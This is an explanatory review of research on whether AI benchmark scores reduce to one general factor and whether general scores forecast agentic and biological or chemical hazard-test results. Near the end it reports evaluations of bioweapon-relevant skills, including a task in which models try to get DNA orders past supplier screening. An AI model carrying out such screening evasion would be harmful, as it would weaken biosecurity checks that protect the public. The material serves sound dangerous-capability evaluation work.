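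These results partly support both explanations. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks came from models having had unequal practice on the tasks, which fits the contingent explanation. But once the models had equal practice, they ranked in largely the same order from task to task. The experiments used open models of different sizes, so this shared ranking may partly reflect size. The results also suggest that a general score should predict a model's performance on a hazardous task better after fine-tuning on that task than at release.

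### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns (2025) argues in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In an ordinary five-factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Models' scores on this factor rose with the logarithm of their parameter count, which accounted for 47% of the variance in those scores.

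The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", which puts size upstream of ability. Ability k of AI model i is

$$f_{ik} = w_k \log n_i + u_{ik}$$

where n is the number of parameters, w is how fast the ability grows with size, and u is the part of the ability that size does not explain. The abilities then determine the task scores through loadings, as in ordinary factor analysis, with an error term for each task. Size can therefore affect a score only by changing an ability.

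Kearns also replaced the straight line between ability and score with a curve like the ECI's, except that it starts at c, the score a model would get by guessing. He did this by transforming each score s into ln((s − c)/(1 − s)). On a task with two options, going from 70% to 75% raises the transformed score by 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.81.

With both changes, the dominant factor disappears. The three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns concludes that the original factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But when he fitted a version with the curve but without size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve alone therefore split the factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

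The split is also only weak evidence that the general component has disappeared, because correlations between the factors can still reflect a general component, as with Burnell and colleagues' three factors. Kearns ran principal component analyses on the untransformed scores, leaving out one task at a time, and the first component always explained at least 73% of the variance.

In the thesis, Kearns also measured the effect of model size more directly, by predicting each task's scores from size alone and then correlating the unexplained variation between tasks. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the general factor, but most of the correlation remains.

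Kearns then tested how well the structured capabilities model predicts tasks outside the data used to estimate the abilities. He left out each task in turn and estimated the abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how it depended on those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared errors on the transformed scores were:

| Predictor | Error on the top 20% of scores |
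|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, Temporal sequences, produced 70% of the gap. Without it, the average errors were 0.89 and 0.99. Predicting from size alone did worse than both methods on every task, so a model's results on other tasks contain a lot of information that its size doesn't. But all 19 tasks came from one benchmark, so the experiment can't show how well either method would predict an unusual skill.

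### How much of it is release date?

Developers rarely publish the sizes of frontier models, so researchers control for release date instead. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on every model. The main sample had 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, so one dimension still dominates in a recent sample.

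Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the dominant factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points has a 95% interval of −5.3 to 32.7, so the true effect could be zero or very large. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Adding training compute to the adjustment did not increase the drop.

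These shares also depend heavily on how the analyst transforms the scores. Kearns's transformation cut the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41% in Kearns's data, but a similar one raised it to 91.8% in Zhu's data.

A prediction test shows more clearly that the general score captures much more than release date. Zhu left out each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores. Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variance, while the average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%.

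Krakauer's older data suggest the same thing. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If date were the only link between them, the two benchmarks would correlate at √0.47 × √0.72, or 0.58. But models that beat the date trend on one also tended to beat it on the other, with a correlation of 0.47, which raises the overall correlation between the benchmarks to about 0.76. No other pair among the five benchmarks had a weaker correlation after the date trend was removed. Removing the trend from all five lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

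Controlling for model size or release date can also remove real differences in capability, because larger and newer models are more capable. A correlation driven by release date can still help predict the next model's results as long as the trend continues, but it doesn't help compare two models released in the same month.

### Did reasoning models break up the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, so his comparison of release periods uses only four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, competition maths (MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September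 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which work through a long chain of steps before answering.

The second figure, 64%, comes from four models. With so few, chance alone creates large correlations, and the first component of four unrelated tests would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average. The 64% is therefore close to what we would expect with no general factor, but it isn't evidence that the factor has gone. The group's average correlation is 0.43, and with four models the 95% confidence interval around a single correlation of that size runs from −0.91 to 0.98. In Krakauer's own simulations of unrelated tests, the first component reaches 64% one time in twenty even with seven models. He accepts that the data can't confirm a second dimension.

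The decline also disappears when he analyses all the models together. As he adds them in order of release, the first component's share of the variance peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. Older and much weaker models dominate the pooled data, so this doesn't rule out a recent change.

A better comparison adds GPQA Diamond and uses seven models from each of two earlier periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. Both figures are well above chance, so a general factor exists even among models released within months of one another. Krakauer attributes the fall to diverging model designs, including mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. However, the fall came before the reasoning models, and a narrower range of ability could also have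 caused it.

Krakauer also reports that skills trade off against one another once he removes the general component, with the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks averaging −0.24. But removing a component that weights five benchmarks equally forces each model's five residuals to sum to zero, which makes the average correlation about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests a smaller division between difficult reasoning and routine execution.

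### Why correlations fall when models are similar

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the fall that range restriction causes. Suppose a hazard test correlates with the general score at r across all models. In standardised units, the general score contributes r² of the test's variance and the residual contributes 1 − r². Now keep only the frontier models, whose general scores have u times the original spread (standard deviation). The general score's contribution shrinks to r²u², but the residual stays the same size. The new correlation is

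$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With r = 0.90 and half the spread, the formula gives a correlation of 0.45/√(0.19 + 0.2025), or 0.72. With a quarter of the spread, it gives 0.46. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear, that models scatter around it equally at every level, and that the general score determines which models remain.

The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, a hazard test with a reliability of 0.90. Its last column gives the chance that the general score and the hazard test rank two randomly chosen models in the same order, assuming normally distributed scores.

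| Spread of general scores | Correlation | Variance from general score | Specific variance | Noise | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.90 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 52% | 23% | 25% | 76% |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 21% | 37% | 42% | 65% |

The hazard test is the same in every row. If its scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, the typical gap between a model's score and its predicted score is 8.7 points. The gap is the same among the frontier models in the bottom row, but their scores have a standard deviation of only 9.8 points. The general score therefore still predicts a frontier model's hazard score to within the same error, but it gives little information about which frontier model is more dangerous.

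This matters when a developer has to decide whether its newest model needs stronger safeguards. The useful comparison is usually with the last few models, which the developer has already assessed, rather than with much weaker models from years ago. A correlation of 0.90 across a whole leaderboard overstates how useful the general score is for this decision. Domain-specific skill makes up 9% of the variance across all models but 37% in the bottom row, so a hazard test can add more information at the frontier. The share due to noise also grows, to 42%, so evaluators need more questions or repeated runs to measure that skill.

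Range restriction could also explain why the share of variance explained by one dimension fell from 92% to 77% in Krakauer's analysis. With five benchmarks, those shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 because they share one factor, halving the spread of that factor lowers their correlation to 0.69. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ.

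Epoch AI's researchers similarly warn that the correlations in their table of benchmarks depend partly on which models each benchmark covers. Results on METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

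### Closely matched models

Changing the mix of models can even reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlate at −0.64 in one set of 188 models. Across models of widely varying size, the correlation is about +0.5. *BenchScope* attributes most of the reversal to the sizes of the models in each set.

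The difference greatly affects any combined score. An equally weighted average of two standardised tests correlates with each of them at √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the tests. The average's correlation with each test is therefore 0.87 when r is 0.5, but only 0.42 when r is −0.64. An average can thus represent both skills well across models of widely varying sizes but represent both poorly in a different group of models.

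*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) measured how well a general score orders closely matched models at the current frontier. It used Artificial Analysis results from November 2026 for 30 models on nine benchmarks; 19 of the models had been released since the start of October. For each benchmark, Lin and Lin ranked these 19 models on the other eight and picked pairs from the top half that were no more than three places apart. A general score fitted to those eight benchmarks predicted the order on the ninth 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score fitted to only four benchmarks was right 69% of the time.

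Some of the errors are unavoidable, because different parts of the same benchmark can rank models differently. Lin and Lin also split saved answers to maths competition questions in half and looked at models that scored at least 95% on the first half. Of the 32 pairs of these models that differed by one correct answer on the first half, 24 were in the same order on the second half and eight were reversed.

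## Can a general score forecast results on tasks it was not built from?

General scores can usually forecast results on a new task to within about two to seven percentage points if similar models have already been tested on it with the same tools. Forecasts made a year ahead have had larger errors. Every method needs some models that already succeed at the task, but a developer who wants early warning of a new dangerous skill may not have any.

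### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it, mainly compute (the number of arithmetic operations). It normally holds only within one family of models, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skill. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead predicted performance from standard benchmark results, which let them combine models from many families without training new ones.

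Ruan and colleagues collected results on eight benchmarks for 77 open base models, which have not had instruction tuning, from 21 families. They then ran a principal component analysis on the results. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasises maths and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. They kept all three and described each model with three numbers instead of one general score.

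They then fitted a logistic curve from those three numbers to the results on a new task:

$$Y_m = (1 - h) + h\,\sigma\big(\beta_1 S_{m1} + \beta_2 S_{m2} + \beta_3 S_{m3} + \alpha\big)$$

Y is model m's accuracy on the new task, the S terms are its three component scores, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula. The weights β and the constant α are fitted. The term 1 − h is a floor for models that are only guessing. It could range from 0 to 20% in the fit, and was usually 0.

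Finally, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and used it to predict the results of the other 30. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had called "emergent" because the skill seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Data from dozens of models, rather than a handful, showed that the apparent jump was the steep part of a smooth curve. Benchmark results predicted the stronger models' accuracy much better than training compute did.

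Three components gave the most reliable forecasts across the tasks. For three-digit subtraction, the fitted weight was 39.6 on the third component and 6.0 on the first, although the third explains less than 9% of the variance in benchmark scores. A component that explains little of the variance can therefore be important for predicting one skill, and a single general score would leave it out.

For agentic tasks, Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and AgentBoard, with fewer than 30 instruction-tuned models. They held out the top 10% of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predicted scores were close to the actual ones, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the models used for the fit. But only two models were held out, both released in 2023.

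The fitted AgentBench formula depends mostly on two benchmarks, with a weight of 2.63 on HumanEval (short programming tasks) and 2.34 on MMLU (academic knowledge). No other weight exceeds 0.9. Ten extra points on HumanEval would raise a predicted AgentBench score of 30% to about 36%.

### Later tests of the method

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 so that they couldn't be adjusted later. That September they checked the formulas on 20 newer base models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used in the fit. The forecasts held up well on the "emergent" tasks. They were somewhat off for arithmetic word problems answered without step-by-step reasoning, but still better than forecasts based on compute. This check did not cover agentic tasks. On AgentBench, the curve underestimated the strongest models when the researchers held out the top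 fifth of models instead of the top tenth.

In the results from Kearns, the method's accuracy varied widely by task. Its average squared error, on the transformed scores, was 0.09 for questions about a table of penguins and 10.1 for Temporal sequences. On a task where guessing earns nothing, the smaller error corresponds to predicting 75% or 85% when the true score is 80%. The larger could mean predicting 44% when the true score is 95%. Both tasks come from the same benchmark, so good average accuracy across tasks gives little assurance that the method will predict a new one well.

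### Forecasting agents a year ahead

To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, an analyst also has to predict its general score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in two steps in February 2025. They fitted a straight line to predict the general score of the best models from their release date, then a logistic curve to predict a benchmark result from the general score:

$$z = c\,x + d, \qquad y = \sigma(e\,z + f)$$

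Here x is the release date, z is the general score and y is the benchmark result. The paper tests two general scores: the first principal component and the Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on people's votes. It also tests training compute in place of the release date, and forecasts that don't use a general score.

They tested these methods on past data from 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four batches, then predicted each batch after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier batches. The table gives the root mean square error, a typical error that counts large misses more heavily, in percentage points. It covers only models that set a new record when they appeared.

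| General score used | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When forecasts started from the release date, predicting a general score first and then using it to predict the benchmark result cut the error by a quarter to a third. In a separate test across all the models, Pimpale and colleagues assumed the new model's general score was already known. The error was 6.8 points with the principal component, calculated without the benchmark they were predicting, and 8.0 points with the Arena rating. These tests covered only short forecast periods, in some cases two months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for the following year.

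Pimpale and colleagues then forecast results on three agentic benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks; and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts score 1. They based the forecasts on Arena ratings because nearly every frontier model had one. They ran 17 models on the first two benchmarks with a simple scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and takes actions. For RE-Bench, they used METR's results for eight models; METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. A second set of forecasts added the best results from public leaderboards, where other teams had worked harder on their scaffolds.

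| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffolds | Later milestone | 95% interval for the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The milestones for SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench assume the best scaffolds. With the simple scaffold, 90% on SWE-Bench Verified was forecast for January 2028, almost two years later than with the best scaffolds. The RE-Bench interval is nearly eight years wide, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

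In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified and 82% on Cybench. The SWE-Bench Verified result was about six points below the best-scaffold forecast for January, and the Cybench result was 16 points above its forecast. The simple-scaffold forecasts were much too low for both, although Anthropic's test setup may have been better than a simple scaffold.

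The forecast was further off on Cybench, the hazard test. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few teams had tried to get the best possible performance from models on Cybench, so their "best scaffold" data probably understated what models could do. They had also warned that their method did not account for reasoning models, which were then new. Either could explain the larger error, and the two benchmark results aren't enough to tell which one does.

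### From the ECI to task length

METR's time horizon is a useful target for a forecast because it is in meaningful units. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes it as how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes on its own in 50% of attempts. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested whether their general score, the basis of the ECI, predicts time horizons. About 26 models had both measures. The researchers fitted a straight line from the general score to the logarithm of the time horizon using 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The general score explained 85% of the variance in the held-out models (R² = 0.85). The fitted relation, in minutes, is

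$$H = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

where C is the general score before Epoch AI rescales it for the published index. GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, which gives 3.8 minutes. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65, which gives about three hours.

The general score did better than most single benchmarks. Of the 38 benchmarks behind it, 18 shared enough models with METR's data to compare, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-Bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average. METR's tasks are also largely software work, so similar content evidently doesn't guarantee a good forecast when there are few models to fit.

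The R² of 0.85 is uncertain because the held-out group had only about ten models. If we treat it as a squared correlation, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.96. The sample also covers a wide range of ability, which makes a high R² easier to achieve.

The formula is exponential, so an error of only 0.19 in the general score, C, doubles or halves the predicted time horizon. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best models had scores within about 0.2 of one another, so the formula could barely distinguish them.

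The same sensitivity affects long-range forecasts. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' general scores were rising by 0.55 a year, and extrapolated to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. They converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives 11 weeks for a score of exactly 4.4 and nearly 17 weeks for 4.5, so a difference of 0.1 changes the forecast by more than a month.

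### Predicting agentic results from cheap questions

A full run of an agentic benchmark can cost thousands of dollars. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results from models' answers to 100 ordinary questions. They chose the questions separately for each agentic benchmark, from a pool of about 44,000 drawn from 19 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, planning and image understanding. The study used 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

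PACE builds two lists of questions. The first contains those on which models' results correlate most strongly with their agentic scores. The second also favours questions that capture the main patterns in the whole pool, much like a principal component analysis. A regression then predicts a model's agentic score from its answers. Song and colleagues predicted each model's score using data from only the other 13 models, choosing the questions again each time. In the table, the average error is in percentage points, and the last column shows how often PACE correctly picked the better of two models.

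| Agentic benchmark | Average error | Correlation | Rank correlation | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research and tool use) | 5.8 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 90% |

SWE-Bench Verified has both the smallest error and the weakest correlation. Range restriction again explains this, because the models have such similar scores that even poor predictions can have small errors. Song and colleagues also tried lasso regression, a standard method that selects questions and fits weights in one step. Its predictions for SWE-Bench Verified had a correlation of 0.16 with the true scores, but an average error of only 2.8 points. An error of two points is therefore weak evidence that PACE can tell these models apart,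 and the correlation is a better guide. PACE's correlation is 0.61, with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.86 because there are only 14 models.

SWE-Bench Verified involves no images, yet 63 of the 100 questions chosen to predict it came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions separate frontier models especially well. Chance probably also played a part. Even if no question in the pool had a real connection with the agentic benchmark, the 100 most strongly correlated questions would show correlations of at least roughly 0.77 in size, positive or negative, across 13 models. Testing the predictions on left-out models guards against mistaking such luck for accuracy, but it doesn't make the chosen questions a reliable guide to the skills the benchmark requires.

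PACE shows that results on ordinary questions are quite informative about agentic performance, even among frontier models. It doesn't show that a general score would be equally informative, because Song and colleagues chose different questions for each target and didn't compare PACE with a plain average of the 19 benchmarks. All four agentic benchmarks used the same scaffold, so the test excluded one of the largest sources of error in a real forecast.

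### How forecasts fail

A logistic curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so results from models that almost always fail contain little information about the general score at which models will start to succeed. Suppose a model with a general score of 1 solves 1 task out of 100, and a model with a score of 2 solves 2. The logistic curve through these points predicts that a model with a score of 5 will solve 14% of the tasks. If the second model had solved 4 tasks, the prediction would be 75%. A model with a true success rate of 2% will solve 4 or more of the 100 tasks about one time in seven, so luck alone could easily change the forecast from 14% to 75%.

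Ruan and colleagues' forecasts became less certain when few models scored above the guessing level, as with the Persian questions. When they extended the method to harder benchmarks, they left out two on which open models did not yet do meaningfully well, and used stronger models in the fit for some of the others. Ho and colleagues think the ECI method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet, which would make forecasts for them too low. This is a problem for hazard tests, because a warning is most useful before any model can do the task.

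Scaffolding can change a result by more than the typical forecast error. With the same general score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified using the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62.2% using the best public one. The simple scaffold stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and a larger budget might have raised its result. A forecast therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold and budget, and someone who wants to misuse the model can choose a better scaffold and a larger budget.

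Saturation causes errors at the top of the curve. Most of these methods assume that a perfect model would score 100%, but some benchmarks contain faulty questions or wrong answer keys. If the real maximum is 85%, the fitted curve will keep rising after actual scores have levelled off. This may partly explain why the SWE-Bench Verified forecast was too high. The general score can also saturate, because a principal component stops separating models once they have mastered the benchmarks it is built from. Arena ratings avoid this problem, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool, and the pool changes over time.

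A two-step forecast extrapolates the general score and then uses it to predict task results. A new training method can make either step inaccurate. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' general scores rose by 0.35 per year before April 2024 and by 0.69 per year afterwards. Extrapolating from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the scores of the following year's models. An analyst can correct this error by measuring the new model's general score directly.

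A change in the relation between the general score and the task is harder to correct. Suppose a general score is the average of four abilities, and a cyberattack test depends on only one of them, programming. The four abilities were equal in every past model, so the general score predicted the test perfectly. The latest model is at 0 on all four abilities and scores 12% on the test, on a curve with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1. A new training method then raises programming by 1 and does not change the other three abilities. The general score rises by only 0.25, so the old curve predicts 18%, but the model scores 50%.

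Real models show milder versions of this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified than its general score predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Song and colleagues recommend refitting PACE regularly with new models for this reason. Refitting requires running the full agentic benchmark on at least some of those models, so forecasts can reduce the number of full runs but can't replace all of them.

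## Do biological and chemical hazard tests add information to a general score?

Among older open models, a general score predicted hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry about as well as it would predict results on another ordinary benchmark. No one appears to have published correlations between a general score and the harder tests that evaluators now use. Results on those tests suggest that biology tasks don't all rank models the same way, but trials with human participants can't yet show whether the tests predict harm better than a general score does.

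### Hazardous knowledge in older models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) published the best-known figures in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many AI safety benchmarks really measured general capability, so that a developer could pass off an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. As a general score, they used the first principal component of 26 chat models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and language. This component explained 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

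One of these was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues report negative correlations for WMDP because they give models with more hazardous knowledge a lower safety score. The table reverses the sign, and its last two columns are calculated from the correlations with the general score.

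| WMDP subject | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute | Rank variance explained by general score | Typical error, in places out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 | 77% | 3.6 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | 66% | 4.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 | 74% | 3.8 |

Even for biology, predictions from the general score are typically off by about half a standard deviation. A model ranked tenth on the general score could easily rank sixth or fourteenth on hazardous biology. Training compute, known for 21 of the models, predicted results about as well as the general score did, so much of the relationship may reflect larger models having learned more facts.

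Predicting an ordinary benchmark from the general score would leave errors of a similar size. The 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and a thirteenth with the same average correlation to them would correlate at about 0.81 with their average. All three WMDP subjects match or exceed that. Overlapping content may have raised their correlations, since the 12 benchmarks include MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. But the method doesn't produce high correlations for every test. The correlations for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, were between −0.28 and −0.43.

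Some of the variance that the general score doesn't explain is noise. If the biology questions have a reliability of 0.95, and the general score explains 77% of the variance in their results, then about 18% of the variance is reliable but specific to those questions (0.95 − 0.77). The general score is also slightly noisy. Its reliability is about 0.96, given the correlations among its benchmarks, and correcting for that lowers the 18% to about 15%. The same assumptions give about 27% for chemistry. But with only 26 models, the 95% interval for the correlation between biology and the general score runs from about 0.73 to 0.94. Before the correction, the specific variance for biology could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 41%, and the difference between biology and chemistry could be chance.

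These results may not hold for current frontier models. The sample ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. By the range-restriction formula, the biology correlation would fall from 0.875 to 0.67 among models with half the spread in general scores, and to 0.41 among models with a quarter of the spread.

WMDP also no longer separates the strongest models. In June 2025, Ho and Berg described it as largely saturated in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They add that many of its questions resemble those in a science quiz, possibly because its creators built it to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, not to measure practical laboratory skill.

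### Harder tests have fewer questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder and more practical. According to its creator, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it has 322 questions about virology laboratory work, mostly on why an experiment has gone wrong. The questions cover methods that could be misused but leave out overtly hazardous material, and many include images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Ho and Berg. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts in early 2025 (METR, 2026). By April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

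The best VCT score was only about half the maximum, so the test can still separate models from one another. The comparison with experts can no longer show improvement by the best models, because a model can't rank above the 100th percentile.

VCT is closer than WMDP to skills that matter for misuse, but it is still a test of knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that VCT doesn't measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The report also uses only the questions without images, which leaves 107 of the 279 in its version of the test. Two developers' VCT scores may therefore be based on different sets of questions.

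Tests with fewer questions give noisier scores. The next table shows how much a model's score would typically differ from its long-run average if its true success rate were 50%.

| Test | Questions | Typical sampling error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 1.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 2.5 |
| VCT | 322 | 2.8 |
| VCT without images (Beam report) | 107 | 4.8 |
| World Class Biology | 96 | 5.1 |

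World Class Biology is a SecureBio test of rare expert knowledge that requires written answers. If frontier models' true scores on it have a standard deviation of 5 points, the sampling noise from the choice of questions is about as large as the real differences between models, and the test's reliability is only about 0.5. This noise matters less when models find the same questions difficult, since they all answer the same set. Running the test again on the same questions doesn't remove it. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3, but the 0.3 covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

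Writing harder questions is also becoming difficult. Experts score under 15% on World Class Biology, and *When AI outgrows our best scientists* (Donoughe) argues that once models outperform the best experts, those experts can no longer supply reliable answers to mark them against. SecureBio's alternative is to ask models to predict the results of new experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the answers can't have leaked into training data. But with so few results, a few lucky guesses could change which of two models ranks higher.

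### A general score for biology

SecureBio also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several of its tests into one number per model. The index is part of a dashboard covering nine companies and more than three years of models. SecureBio says it uses the same method as the ECI, so correlating the two indices could show how much biology scores depend on general ability. SecureBio's announcement doesn't include this correlation, and there appears to be no published comparison elsewhere.

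Even a very high correlation between the indices wouldn't show that individual biology tests are redundant. Suppose the biology index averages four tests that each load 0.85 on the general factor and are otherwise unrelated. The general factor leaves 28% of each test's variance unexplained, but the unexplained parts mostly cancel out in the average, which correlates with the general factor at about 0.96. A skill that only one of the tests measures could therefore be important for misuse and still barely affect the index.

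Both indices rise over time, so a useful comparison would use only models from the past few months. It would also leave biology benchmarks out of the general score and account for safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse risky questions. Counting refusals as failures would make biology look more independent of general ability than it is, since part of the gap would come from safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

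### Do biology tasks share one factor?

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether models that do well on one biology task also do well on others. It tested eight models with software tools on three tasks. In Fragment Design, a model designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, it tries to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. Each model attempted each task ten times, and the paper compares the results with those of biologists who could program.

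The scores below are percentages and exclude refused attempts. An asterisk means the model refused at least half of the attempts.

| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 39 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71* | over 90% refused | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70* | all refused | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100* | all refused | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94 | 78 | 100 |
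| GPT-5.4 | 91 | all refused | 73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76 | 57 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75 | 44 | 73 |
| Human experts (average) | 33 | 22 | 20 |

Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot are the only two tasks with a score for every model. Their scores correlate at −0.15 across the eight models, with a 95% interval from about −0.77 to 0.62. Leaving out the three models that refused most of the Fragment Design attempts changes the correlation to 0.21. Eight models are too few to estimate this correlation, so the negative value is not strong evidence against a single biology factor.

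Claude Sonnet 4 beat Qwen3.5 by 20 points on Fragment Design but lost to it by 18 points on Screening Evasion. The standard errors are only 1 or 2 points, and neither model refused much, so repeated runs would probably give the same result. No single score per model, whether for general ability or biology, can rank the two correctly on both tasks. This reversal doesn't show that the difference lies in biology, or that it would hold for other tasks of the same kind.

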